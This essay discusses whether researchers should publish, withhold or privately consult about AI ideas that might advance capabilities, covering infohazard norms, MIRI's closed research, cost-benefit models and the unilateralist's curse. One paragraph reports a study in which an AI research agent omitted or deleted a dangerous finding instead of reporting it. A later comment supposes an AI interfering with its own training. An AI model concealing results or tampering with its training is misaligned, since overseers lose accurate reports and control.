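# Whom to consult about an AI idea that may be hazardous

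## The problem of an idea one cannot judge

People who work on AI safety sometimes hesitate to share their ideas. An idea for making an AI system more reliable may also make it more powerful, and anyone who reads about it can use it for either purpose. A researcher at a large AI company can discuss such an idea with colleagues and perhaps consult an internal policy. Someone who works alone and has an idea that may or may not matter has to choose whether to publish it, keep it private, or consult an adviser in confidence.

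Karl Krueger put the difficulty to the readers of LessWrong, a web forum where many researchers on AI risk post. He had an idea for getting current AI systems to deal with the world in a more humanlike way, without any change to their basic design. It might bear on capabilities (what the systems can do), on alignment (whether they reliably do what people intend), or on both. He did not want to post it in case it was a real advance in capabilities. He also doubted that he could have found one. He knew how easily outsiders turn into cranks, and he expected anyone in the field to tell him that they had tried the idea and nothing interesting had happened. He listed seven things he might do:

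- post the idea publicly;
- tell a friend who was closer to AI research than he was;
- email the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of AI risk, in capital letters;
- ask Claude, the chatbot made by the company Anthropic, and obey it;
- spend a week or more working out how to test the idea himself;
- do nothing and forget it;
- something else.

Anthropic first released Claude in March 2023, so the question is no older than that.

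One respondent thought that testing was obviously the best option but a lot to ask for something so speculative, and that Krueger would not be to blame if he did nothing. Telling a friend made sense if he could trust the friend to forget a dangerous idea, but it would probably help less than he hoped, because no one person knows the whole field and an unfamiliar idea is hard to explain to someone without the background. The respondent advised Krueger to run the tests if he had the time and energy. Otherwise, he should post the question without the idea, as he had just done, and drop the matter if no trustworthy AI scientist wrote to him privately.

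Another respondent argued that dropping the idea is sometimes right, but stressed that whoever drops it never finds out whether it mattered. The respondent guessed that maybe thirty people in the 1980s spotted the same dangerous trick with nuclear or biological weapons, and that all of them dropped it. The number is invented, and nobody could check it, because people who successfully suppress an idea leave no record.

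Krueger told a friend and then dropped the idea. That outcome is consistent with the idea having been old, useless, or important.

### Three doubts

Krueger was unsure whether his idea was new, whether it worked, and which kind of research it would help more. Each question takes different knowledge to answer, so a person who can settle one may not be able to help with the others.

Whether an idea is new depends on what other people have already tried. An outsider can search published work, but researchers seldom write up experiments that found no effect, and companies keep much of their work private. Often only an insider can give the reply Krueger expected, "we tried that".

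It takes an experiment to find out whether the idea works. Somebody has to turn it into code, pay for the computing power, and know enough to tell whether a failure comes from the idea or from a bad test. Wide reading doesn't help much with this. An experienced researcher can offer a guess instead, but how useful it is depends on how well experts predict such results.

The remaining doubt is about the idea's consequences. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with fewer resources, such as a training method that reaches the same test scores with half the computing power. Alignment research works on making systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. One example is a test that detects whether a model behaves well only when it has signs of being watched.

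Some results advance both safety and capabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the first model towards answers the second scores highly. Alignment researchers helped develop the method because it makes models follow instructions, but it also helped turn raw text predictors into chatbots that companies could sell. Safety researchers call such an unintended gain a capabilities externality. The forum essay *Anti-Slop Interventions?* claims that most research has implications for both safety and capabilities in practice.

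Specialists disagree about the net effect on safety of even RLHF. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, an essay by a newcomer to the field, cites Andrea Miotti's argument that such work has been bad for safety on balance, and a reply by Paul Christiano, one of the method's developers. People who have watched a famous technique in use for years still dispute its effect, so an outsider is unlikely to be better at judging an untested idea.

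Christiano has at least offered a way to put numbers on capabilities externalities for the field as a whole:

- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. He guesses 1 or 10 percent, depending on how broadly one counts.
- B is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore side effects, compared with what they would have done by working on capabilities directly. He guesses 10 percent.
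- C is how bad it is to speed up capabilities by a month, relative to how good it is to speed up safety by a month. He guesses 10.

In a month of work, safety researchers move safety forward by one month and capabilities forward by A × B months. The ratio of harm to benefit is therefore A × B × C, or 1 percent on the narrow count of safety researchers and 10 percent on the broad one. On these guesses, safety research is well worth its side effects.

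In their essay, the newcomer tries to fit the same model to a single publication. A then becomes the ratio of people who would use the result for alignment to people who would use it for capabilities, and B and C likewise apply to that one result. The newcomer concedes that hard numbers are "essentially impossible to conjure". I think that is right, or nearly so, because even when we roughly know the average for a field, any single idea in it may be far above or below that average.

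The essay's author, who like Krueger had something to publish and little experience, decided to show it to someone more senior. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, objected in the comments that newcomers "wildly overthink the harms of publishing", and that the anxiety drives some of them out of the field. Another respondent, who fears that safety researchers have sped up AI, still agreed that a first project rarely makes a big difference. The author later added a note accepting Nanda's criticism and saying that someone so new to the field could not judge how hazardous a piece of research was, and that the determination never to advance capabilities at all had slowed the author's own progress.

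Discoverers can disagree about what to do with a result even when none of them doubts it. In *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) had four AI models act as autonomous research agents. The prompt told each model that it had found and verified a result that no human could find in a lifetime, listed that result with some routine ones, and asked for a report. It did not label any result dangerous, but it mentioned that reports often leak to the military. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93 percent of its reports, and in 57 percent of episodes it deleted the result and did not report it. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 rarely deleted anything, and always disclosed it when they did. The line about the military encourages concealment, so the percentages are a poor guide to how the models would behave in ordinary research. The scenario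 is a weaker explanation for the difference between the models, since all four faced the same one.

### Information hazards and exfohazards

What Krueger feared is usually called an information hazard, or infohazard. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), whose *Information Hazards* defines it as a risk arising from the spread of true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Bostrom excluded the harm that false beliefs do, so an idea that does not work is not an information hazard in his sense, however alarming it sounds.

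Bostrom distinguished hazards partly by the kind of information being shared. Specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, are a data hazard. With an idea hazard, the general idea is enough, because a capable developer can work out the rest. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb. Krueger's idea, if it was hazardous at all, was an idea hazard. He had no code or data to lock away, and explaining the idea to an adviser would have meant revealing nearly everything he had.

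Bostrom also described the attention hazard, in which drawing attention to an idea adds to the danger even though the idea is already public. Someone looking for a way to do harm has many options to consider, and visible concern about one of them narrows the search. Clumsy secrecy can have the same effect. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Learning that an idea is old therefore does not quite settle whether to publicise it. Krueger's post took a slight risk of this kind by naming the general area of his idea, though it gave very little detail.

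Bostrom's broad definition covers information that hurts the person who learns it, and also information that helps one job applicant beat another. In *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* (2022), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to keep the word for information that people would themselves prefer not to hear, such as the ending of a novel they are halfway through. The DNA sequence of smallpox, by contrast, doesn't harm the person who reads it and might even benefit an unscrupulous reader, but society is better off if nobody has it. Yudkowsky worried that "infohazard" had picked up mystical connotations that would carry over to this more mundane danger. He liked a reader's suggestion, "outfohazard", but his mind kept changing it to "exfohazard", so he settled on that.

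The new word, "exfohazard", caught on only in part. One later reviewer of Yudkowsky's post had never seen it before, and argued for leaving "infohazard" to Bostrom and to the people in biodefence who use it his way; another reviewer used "exfohazard" all the time. A commenter on *Publishing alignment research and infohazards* defined it as "information that should not be leaked", which is handy but doesn't specify who is harmed. Yudkowsky meant information that helps the average person who hears it, yet does net harm to others if many people know it. A capabilities advance of the sort Krueger imagined would fit the first half of that definition, since knowing it did him no harm. It would fit the second half if other people's use of it did more harm than good, which he could not judge.

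### The questions Kosoy asked

In *Needed* (September 2020), Vanessa Kosoy asked other alignment researchers for a shared policy on such cases. She thought it unreasonable to expect every researcher to work out the answers alone, because this takes an understanding of how science progresses as well as technical knowledge of AI. Organisations might have their own rules, but as far as she knew they did not share or coordinate them, and steps that are sensible for each group individually can lead to a bad result for all.

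Kosoy asked what criteria decide whether to publish a result, and where a researcher can get advice on that decision. She also asked what should happen to a potentially dangerous result in the meantime, including whether it should circulate in a narrow circle, which circle that should be, and whether anyone should run experiments on it in secret. She offered no answers but listed some complications. A result might bring powerful AI closer and still be worth publishing if it makes a good outcome more likely. The hazard sometimes becomes clear only after the work has begun. She also expected the case for secrecy to grow stronger as single groups came close to building safe, generally capable AI on their own.

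One respondent proposed rating a result on how much progress it makes towards some ingredient that transformative AI still lacks, how concrete it is (from an abstract idea to a practical method), and how original it is. Krueger could have rated his idea near the bottom for concreteness. He could not have rated its originality without knowing the field, and to rate its progress he would have needed a list of the missing ingredients, which the respondent warned might itself be hazardous to write down. Another respondent doubted that any policy made in advance could classify results that are surprising by nature, and wanted researchers to discuss each case with a few senior people. Others pointed to options between secrecy and full publication. One is staged release, in which a developer gives a result to successively wider groups and decides again before each step whether to continue, much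 as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019.

Kosoy said in the discussion that she wanted to withhold things from the wider AI community more than from the general public. This makes a discoverer's choice of adviser both difficult and important, because the people best placed to say whether an idea is new and likely to work are often the people most able to build on it.

Years later, researchers were still asking how to handle hazardous ideas. LessWrong's index page, *Information Hazards*, lists a question from November 2022 about the best current policy for safety research, and one from October 2024 about how to find others who have come across the same hazard without revealing it to the public. The matching page on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Information hazard*, lists a question from March 2023 about how to navigate potential infohazards.

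The proposed answers fall into four groups. Some researchers would withhold ideas about AI by default and discuss them only with people they trust. Others would publish by default, because they think most ideas do little harm and benefit much from criticism. A third group would share more cautiously, asking a few advisers first to guard against the unilateralist's curse, where any one of several people can release an idea, so the most optimistic of them decides for everybody. The fourth option is to consult a standing reviewer, such as an infohazard coordinator, whom an organisation names to decide, or help decide, who may know a sensitive result.

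## Withhold by default or publish by default

Both sides agree that a new technique for making training a hundred times faster should stay private, and that an essay on how to reason more clearly can be published. They disagree about whether the default should be to publish or withhold ideas like Krueger's, whose effects the discoverer cannot estimate.

### MIRI's closed research

In November 2018 MIRI made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, explained that results would stay internal unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

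MIRI was doing what Soares called deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. His example was infinity. At ten he was as confused about it as the best mathematicians of 1700, who could not have explained why 8 plus infinity is still infinity. His confusion had cleared by twenty because he had learned the better concepts that later mathematicians worked out. MIRI wanted to do the same for the idea of "aiming" a powerful AI system at a chosen task.

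Nobody can tell where basic concepts will lead, and Soares gave two comparisons to show how much this matters. In interval arithmetic, a computer stores a lower and an upper bound for each number and carries both through every operation, so that the user knows how large the error can be. Its discovery provides a new way of doing arithmetic but doesn't make any calculation faster. If insights about alignment are like interval arithmetic, MIRI should spread them as widely as it can. But they might be more like probability theory, which was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. Probability theory can't sort pictures of cats by itself, and an engineer can build a program that does so without thinking much about probability. If alignment insights are of this second kind, publishing them might do harm, and it might take five or ten years for anyone to find out.

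This worry is smaller if very capable AI is close, because new theory would not have time to influence how people build it. Soares accepted that, but MIRI's staff disagreed about how close such AI was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if it was very close.

He also argued that secrecy helps people think. MIRI's researchers had been shying away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked, and checking was slow. Anna Salamon, a board member, recalled how "paranoidly" the institute had vetted logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, even though it involved no engineering. When MIRI held closed retreats, where everyone understood that nothing would be released without a long and irritating process, researchers reported thinking more freely. Under the new policy, they could tell colleagues an idea first and worry about its safety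 only if somebody wanted to release it.

Soares expected outsiders to miss little in the meantime. He compared MIRI's work at that stage to Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of laboratory notes on electromagnetism, which most scientists could sensibly leave unread until James Clerk Maxwell had turned them into a few equations. Soares acknowledged substantial drawbacks: MIRI would find it harder to recruit, get less criticism from visitors and remote researchers, and have less to show donors. It hoped to make up some of the loss in recruitment but expected to bear most of the other losses in full.

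In December 2020 MIRI reported that the research programme had largely failed, and that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as the main effort. At the start of 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that the field was very unlikely to solve alignment in time, and put policy and public communication ahead of research. Ambitious theoretical work often fails when it is published too, so this failure is weak evidence against secrecy. It is somewhat stronger evidence against the claim that secrecy speeds up research, which was based on how free the researchers felt, without comparing what they produced.

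MIRI's policy also suits an institute better than a lone discoverer. Soares's researchers gave up an outside audience but gained colleagues to whom they could say anything, while Krueger would have given up the audience without that benefit.

### Leake's test

Leake (May 2024) extended the default of withholding to everyone in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*. Leake treats nearly all ideas about AI as potential exfohazards and tells researchers to ask whether an idea helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, rather than just whether it helps alignment. Unless they have good reason to think it does, they should keep quiet.

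Leake had several reasons to expect the answer to be no. Far more people work on capabilities, with far more money, so a public idea mostly reaches capabilities researchers. A design for a safe system is usually a few changes away from a design for an unsafe one, and people who copy it carelessly will make those changes. Alignment also has more steps that must be done in sequence, so it suffers more when everything speeds up. Leake's most unusual argument was that people who take alignment seriously tend to reason better, and therefore need other people's ideas less than capabilities researchers do.

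The post then responds to excuses a discoverer might make for publishing. One is that the idea is too minor to matter, but Leake replied that even a small push in the wrong direction counts, because the overall risk depends on many small pushes. Another is that the idea is already public, but publicity comes in degrees, and one can still avoid raising it from 85 percent to 87. Bostrom's attention hazard applies here to a whole field. Most researchers have not heard of most of the published ideas that would help them, so a reminder can do harm. Calling an idea dangerous doesn't prevent this, because readers also learn from the warning that the idea is powerful.

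Leake said that no infrastructure existed for sharing such research privately, and suggested keeping ideas to oneself. Leake added that anyone who found that too hard could stop thinking about AI and take up Factorio, a computer game about building factories.

Leake was milder in the discussion. The aim was partly to make people weigh the decision at all, because many published by reflex, and Leake agreed that they should do whatever had the best expected result. Leake also named research that seemed good to publish, mostly on what goals to give an AI system rather than how to make it pursue them. One commenter still objected that merely using the word "agency" in the context of AI helped capabilities.

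Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, defended part of the case on different grounds. He worried that work that makes AI systems more helpful in the short run also makes them more profitable, which attracts investors who do not pay for the risk of catastrophe. On this view, publishing a result can do harm even if no capabilities researcher reads the paper, as long as some company uses the result to improve a product. The argument is strongest for techniques that are nearly ready to use and much weaker for speculative ideas with no code.

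Leake's test is hard to apply for a discoverer who cannot judge an idea, because it requires knowing whether the effect is positive or negative, which is what Krueger did not know. In practice the answer comes from Leake's general belief that published AI research nearly always favours capabilities, and the people who replied mostly attacked that belief.

### Would anyone notice?

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, was sympathetic to caution but thought Leake badly underestimated how hard it is to advance capabilities. He argued that most machine learning papers make no real progress. Everyone in the field already has a favourite idea and is trying to persuade others to work on it, so someone without a reputation struggles to get a hearing even when they are right. Gao concluded that broad ideas are worth little by themselves, and that the valuable knowledge is which of them are correct.

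Lawrence Chan, another alignment researcher, agreed and pointed to the field's history. Several of the tricks that made neural networks easier to train worked for reasons other than the ones their inventors gave. A great deal of brilliant work on Bayesian neural networks, which estimate the uncertainty of their predictions, turned out to be basically useless. Textbooks seldom mention the clever failures, so newcomers overestimate how much insight contributed to progress. Researchers outside the leading companies also cannot see how far those companies have got, so they can easily mistake an old idea for a new one.

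Chan did make an exception for someone who finds a cheap way to improve training and confirms in small or medium-sized experiments that it works. In Chan's view, that person should think again before publishing. This implies that the hazard comes mostly from the evidence that an idea works, so the week or more of testing that Krueger was considering could itself have added to the hazard. Almost nobody would have believed his idea before the test, but people might have acted on it after a successful one.

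John Wentworth, who works on the theory of alignment, had turned a similar argument into a general policy in July 2022, which he called the "Nobody Cares" model. He argued that the median paper gets roughly no citations from people other than its authors, and that most theoretical ideas do nothing useful in practice. Turning a good one into a working system takes months and often needs further insights. Practitioners know this, so they ignore theory until they see a flashy demonstration. A theorist who produces no demonstrations therefore has a fair amount of privacy by default, even when publishing.

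Wentworth wrote that this protection fails for people who are already famous outside alignment, and that it isn't good enough for work that would directly produce a large gain in capabilities, because even a handful of readers is too many. He would not publish such work and might not tell anyone about it. A researcher who relies on being ignored also has to stay obscure, since a later success will lead people to read the earlier papers.

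### The people who are looking

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, accepted that ordinary practitioners ignore theory, but he was worried instead about a few pioneers who are working on the next big idea long before it is fashionable. He imagined a world in which the fastest vehicle is a train and the newspapers follow every improvement in railway track. Somebody in that world is trying to build the first rocket and is stuck because he lacks heat-resistant tiles. He reads the obscure literature on tiles rather than the train news, and he will recognise the right paper when he finds it.

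Wentworth considered this publicly and was largely persuaded. Hardly anyone does technical work on abstraction, his own subject, so a pioneer who searched for it would probably find his work and need only a few days to read it, without a demonstration. Byrnes proposed working out the whole path to human-level AI, telling nobody, and then never publishing any part of it. He admitted that this would be hard to do.

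It is hard to say how common such pioneers are, and Byrnes gave no estimate. But the rocket builder in his argument already knows that he needs tiles. It follows that an obscure idea is more likely to be found and used if it fills a gap some specialist has already identified than if it is equally good but answers a question nobody is asking, though an outsider usually cannot tell which kind of idea it is.

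Kosoy thought the "Nobody Cares" model was self-defeating, because she did not see how her work could help if nobody cared about it. She did not expect to build safe AI in her basement or solve alignment alone. Whoever builds AI would have to know of the work and use it, and other researchers would have to extend it. To attract them, the field would have to offer some recognition, which obscure work cannot bring. She accepted that her theory might advance capabilities, but was willing to take that risk because she thought AI built on theoretical understanding was more likely to go well than AI built by trial and error, even if the theory made it arrive sooner.

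Wentworth answered that alignment research does not need a wide audience, because people who have thought hard about the problem know which questions to search for. That is true, but it makes his model somewhat less reassuring, because Byrnes's pioneer can also find an obscure paper by knowing what to look for.

Another commenter worried that a theorist who judges each small result harmless will publish nearly all of them, until one new insight combines with the rest into a clear advance in capabilities and the theorist stops publishing. By then 95 percent of what anyone needs is public, and some other researcher can supply the last 5 percent without thinking. Wentworth disagreed. He guessed that publishing 95 percent of the insights would cut the average time before an outsider made the same advance by about 10 percent, and that publishing all of them would cut it by only about 20 percent,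 provided there was no flashy demonstration. He compared the insights to a software library. If the library is 95 percent complete, people who need it will probably start from scratch, and few will find even the finished version unless somebody shows it off.

These are guesses about an average outsider, so they are not an answer to Byrnes. More damagingly, Wentworth also conceded that theory good enough to help with alignment is the theory most likely to help with capabilities, and that he would most regret publishing in the cases where his work had succeeded.

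The model also depends on human readers having too little time to read everything, and this part of it has aged. A commenter pointed out as early as 2022 that an AI system trained on the web doesn't have that limit. Wentworth thought this a very small consideration because a system able to take over the world could work out the ideas for itself. Another commenter replied that a less capable system, able to interfere with its own training but not to foresee the results, might still learn something from the literature.

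### What silence costs

The case for publishing so far is that it does little harm. Supporters of publishing also think it does a lot of good, and that withholding ideas would hurt alignment research more than it would hurt capabilities research.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, replied to Leake with a rough calculation. More than ten people work on capabilities for every one who works on safety. If all the safety researchers were equally talented and switched to capabilities full time, they would speed up capabilities progress by less than 10 percent. If they stopped publishing, and this halved their productivity, safety research would slow by 50 percent. Withholding research would make sense only if safety researchers were much better at advancing capabilities than capabilities researchers are. Leake offered RLHF as a case where safety work had disproportionately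 helped capabilities. Greenblatt was sceptical of the example, though he thought it plausible that people worried about safety had sped up AI by working on capabilities directly.

The 50 percent is an assumption, but there are reasons to think the loss would be large. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan listed some of them when they examined whether to publish work on the inner mechanisms of neural networks. People who expect to publish take more care that their findings hold up. Others can correct and extend published work. Newcomers and people without connections can read it, unlike a private document passed around among friends, and employers and funders notice them through their own publications.

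Chan disputed Leake's claim that alignment researchers need fewer ideas from outside, arguing that criticism may also be worth more in alignment than elsewhere. Someone who changes how a network trains can see within hours or days whether its prediction errors fall, but nobody has a comparable measurement for a theory of how AI systems might come to deceive their developers. Theorists learn less from experiments, so they have more need of colleagues who will tell them when they are wrong. Chan suspected that the underlying disagreement was about the value of existing alignment research. If that research were worthless, or were capabilities research under another name, researchers should stop publishing it. But Leake should then argue that it is worthless, and could show a few examples in confidence to a third party if they were too dangerous to post.

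Neel Nanda also discussed the effect on newcomers in a contribution to the piece by Hobbhahn and Chan. He thought people should give some thought to whether to publish a result that would directly help a capabilities researcher but teach nobody much about how models work. He did not think they should try to trace the effects of basic insights that someone else might one day build on, because this is too hard and tends to paralyse people who try. He considered "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard. He cared more about which projects people choose, since a project that would be harmful to publish was probably the wrong one to start.

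The newcomer who wrote *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* had replied to Nanda that publication is irreversible. Nanda answered that almost any comment on the internet is irreversible, and that what matters is how large the expected harm is. That seems correct for a typical first project. But a low average harm is less reassuring about rare cases, and Hobbhahn and Chan noted that most of the benefits and harms of research come from a few results. A researcher who has published five minor papers without incident has learned almost nothing about whether it is safe to publish a major one.

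### Millidge against the infohazard habit

Beren Millidge, who used to favour withholding, made the most thorough case against it in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023). He described what he saw happen in the AI safety community when people treated their ideas as infohazards. He had worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company with a formal secrecy policy.

He wrote that people had told him many times that they had a "super infohazardous" idea. When they eventually let him hear it, it turned out to have been in the published literature for years, with mixed results, which was why they had never heard of it. They hadn't searched the literature, which is tedious and seems pointless for an idea one has already decided not to pursue. But a person who never checks will keep believing that dangerous ideas are easy to come by, and will see more and more of them.

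Millidge thought the search would usually have settled the question. Thousands of people look for ways to improve AI systems, and most simple ideas have occurred to some of them. A gap in the literature may only mean that several doctoral students tried the obvious thing, failed and moved on.

Status makes the problem worse, because people who say they have an idea too dangerous to share are claiming to be both brilliant and responsible, and no one can check. Millidge compared this to a market in which traders cannot bet against a stock, so its price only goes up. He also compared it, uncharitably by his own account, to a party of socialist intellectuals who all have ideas for billion-dollar companies but are too principled to found them. Inside an organisation, access to secrets becomes a mark of rank, and a leader can deflect questions by saying the real reasons are too hazardous to explain.

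He proposed that people call an idea infohazardous only when they have strong evidence for all of the following:

- it advances capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference;
- it works on real systems at scale;
- the field does not already know of it;
- it has no use for safety that might outweigh the harm.

Krueger's idea would have failed the second condition at once, since he had tested nothing, and by Millidge's standard he could have posted it.

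Byrnes liked much of the essay as a description of what Millidge had seen, but did not accept the conditions as a general rule. He thought the label was the wrong thing to argue about, because a discoverer has to decide what to say, to whom, and in what setting. If a random person announces that some neglected approach is the future of AI, nobody listens, even if it is true. The same claim from a famous researcher in a keynote, or from someone who releases working code, could change what the field does.

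Byrnes objected most to Millidge's demand for results at scale. If much more powerful AI comes from a new kind of system, the early versions will be worse than existing systems and may not work at all for a long time. Byrnes thought the most hazardous AI research in the world might be obscure theoretical work on the brain. None of that work would count under Millidge's conditions, because the models it produces do nothing impressive, but they could still be pieces of a design that does.

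Byrnes preferred to ask whether capabilities researchers would find and publish the idea anyway before it mattered. If so, a discoverer with other useful work can keep the idea private and lose little. This policy also keeps the discoverer from wasting time on ideas that turn out to be wrong. But the discoverer learns less, because they get none of the criticism that Millidge wanted people to seek and might wait years for somebody else to publish the idea.

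Much of their disagreement is about whether AI will advance by improving existing methods or by replacing them. If it advances by improving them, a hazardous idea should show measurable gains fairly early, so it is reasonable to demand evidence, but if it advances by replacing them, the evidence may come too late. Millidge's observations about people hold in either case, though they are one man's recollections, and he doesn't say how many secret ideas he heard or how he came to hear them. Still, an idea is a poor candidate for secrecy if its owner has never looked it up.

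Neither default has become standard. In February 2025, Liu and Writer's *Can knowledge hurt you* used an animated video to explain exfohazards to a general audience. It covered the risks of both dangerous knowledge and too much secrecy.

### The ratio rule

Some researchers have tried to replace the defaults with a calculation. A simple rule from the discussion of Wentworth's post is to publish a result if its ratio of alignment value to capabilities value is higher than the average for all research. That average is low because a lot of research, such as work on faster chips, has no alignment value, so almost anything with some use for alignment will exceed it.

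The commenter who brought up the rule also built a model that shows when it works. Suppose, with figures chosen only for illustration, that powerful AI arrives after another 100 units of capabilities progress, and that it is safe if enough alignment progress has accumulated by then. The world produces 1 unit of alignment for every 10 of capabilities, so without any new paper AI will arrive with 10 units of alignment. A discoverer then publishes a paper worth 2 units of alignment and 10 of capabilities, a ratio of 0.2, which is twice the world's. The world produces 9 more units of alignment during the remaining 90 units of capabilities progress, so AI arrives sooner but with 11 units of alignment. If safety requires more than 10 units and no more than 11, AI is safe only because the paper was published.

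This assumes that the discoverer knows the world's ratio but not how much alignment is needed. Suppose instead that the discoverer knows safety requires 50 units of alignment but is unsure of the world's future ratio. One paper can then affect the outcome only if the world is going to come close to 50 anyway, which means producing 1 unit of alignment for every 2 of capabilities. Without the paper, AI arrives with exactly 50 and is safe. With it, the world produces 45 units of alignment over the remaining 90 units of capabilities and the paper adds 2, for a total of 47, which is too little for safety.

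Another commenter thought it better to use the ratio of the work that remains, instead of the world's ratio, and to publish a result only if it supplies a larger fraction of the remaining alignment work than of the remaining capabilities work. The paper here supplies 4 percent of the remaining alignment work and 10 percent of the remaining capabilities work, so under this rule its author should keep it private.

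The answer is different again for pessimists who think alignment research will fall far short whatever happens. On their view, a little more of it is worth nothing and the paper only brings the date forward, so they should favour delay in the hope that help comes from elsewhere. The commenter's example of such help was a portal opening to a wiser civilisation, but an international treaty would also count. Wentworth rejected the ratio rule for the related reason that research can be better than average and still not be enough.

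This model treats progress as a liquid that comes in interchangeable units, which the commenter admitted was dubious. A proof that rules out a whole approach to alignment, for example, has no obvious size in those units. The model still shows that "better than average" is the right standard only under particular beliefs about what is unknown.

### Christiano's estimate and what would reverse it

Paul Christiano estimated that the harm from capabilities externalities was between 1 and 10 percent of the benefit of safety research. He also objected to judging research by its ratio of safety to capabilities progress. He would rather have 10 units of safety with 1 of capabilities than 1 unit of safety with none, although the second has a perfect ratio. He argued that one should subtract the harm of faster timelines from the safety progress, at whatever exchange rate seems right.

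His estimate is the product A × B × C, and harm exceeds benefit when the product is greater than 1. A is the share of AI researchers who work on safety, B is how much they advance capabilities by accident relative to how much they would on purpose, and C is the relative badness of faster capabilities. If A is 10 percent and C is 10, harm exceeds benefit only if B is above 100 percent, meaning that safety researchers would do more for capabilities by accident than on purpose.

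One participant in the exchange held a similar view, that safety researchers were unusually good at imagining new kinds of AI system, and cited Christiano's own early work on human feedback as an example. Christiano replied that safety researchers have many interesting ideas but that most of them are irrelevant to progress, because the field has consistently gained more from spending money on larger models than from being clever. He expected a 10 percent increase in the number of people working directly on capabilities to speed up progress by only about 3 percent, since researchers get in each other's way and computing power is limited.

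Another participant agreed that the balance of safety against capabilities is what ultimately matters, but did not trust researchers to calculate it, because they are uncertain, compete with one another, and want to believe that their own work is good. He wanted them to follow a stricter rule and choose projects that affect general capabilities as little as possible. His reasons for distrust are fair grounds for suspicion when the person who wants to publish estimates a low B, but they do not show that B is high for the field.

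C is easier to dispute because it depends on what else people would do with an extra month. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* quotes a passage in which Christiano explained that he thought C had once been much lower than 10, because hardly anybody was making useful preparations, and that it would rise as governments and the public began to respond. MIRI's position since 2024 amounts to a very large C. If alignment research will not finish in time, a month of it is worth little, while a month of delay gives governments longer to agree on a halt. With A and B at 10 percent, harm exceeds benefit once C passes 100. If a narrow count of safety researchers puts A at 1 percent, C has to pass 1,000.

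Christiano compared doing safety research with not doing it, but a researcher who withholds results still does the research and loses only the part of its value that depends on other people seeing it. Greenblatt assumed that withholding would reduce the field's progress by half. If we combine the two estimates, with A at 10 percent and C at 10, publishing is better as long as B is smaller than the share of progress lost by withholding. With B at 10 percent, publishing is better by five to one if that share is 50 percent, and withholding is better by two to one if it is only 5 percent.

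That last figure is not absurd for a well-connected researcher. Hobbhahn and Chan observed that most of the direct benefit of a piece of alignment research comes from a small group working on similar topics, and a member of that group can share a document with the others privately. Krueger belonged to no such group, so if he stayed silent, any value his idea had for alignment would be lost entirely. On these numbers, he should have published unless the idea was likely to help capabilities far more than safety research usually does.

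## The argument for asking a few people first

Christiano's and Greenblatt's figures describe safety research as a whole, and Krueger could not tell whether his idea was typical of it. Some researchers therefore think a discoverer should have a few other people look at the idea before following either default.

Hobbhahn and Chan advised interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, to ask someone more senior if they were unsure about publishing. They also suggested first sharing work likely to advance AI capabilities with a small circle of trusted people. Like Nanda, they thought a first project without a mentor was very unlikely to do a lot of harm, but they wanted anyone convinced of a danger to contact someone with more experience.

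Their piece also shows why consulting one senior person may not be enough. They asked several researchers whether such work should be public, and found the answers hard to combine. Nanda wanted to publish most of it and make it easy to build on. Soares would have liked a large community whose members shared results freely with each other but with no one else. Stephen Casper thought that if work was too risky to publish, it was often better not to do it at all. If a newcomer had written to only one of them, the advice would have depended a good deal on which one.

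A respondent to Kosoy argued that consulting people is useful even if they are no wiser than the discoverer. When researchers all decide alone, the one with the laxest safety standards decides for everyone, but if they first talk to senior colleagues, the decision falls to the organisation with the laxest standards. The respondent thought this would help considerably but would not be a full solution, because organisations would still have to coordinate and might become defensive about sharing safety work.

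### The unilateralist's curse

The respondent was describing the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates it with a group of scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most think it too dangerous to publish. One disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. Nobody in the story is selfish, and the scientist who talks may be as good a judge as the rest. He decides the matter because he is the most optimistic. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder wins and the highest of many estimates is usually too high.

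Bostrom and colleagues turn this into a simple model. Suppose that releasing a result has a true value of −1, so the world is better off without it. Five people each estimate this value with an independent random error, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. They are as likely to underestimate the value as to overestimate it, and about two-thirds of their estimates fall within 1 of the truth. Each person releases the result if their estimate is above zero.

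- One person releases it only if their error is greater than +1, which happens 16 percent of the time.
- That person holds back the other 84 percent of the time, so all five hold back with probability 0.84⁵, or 42 percent.
- At least one of them releases it the remaining 58 percent of the time.

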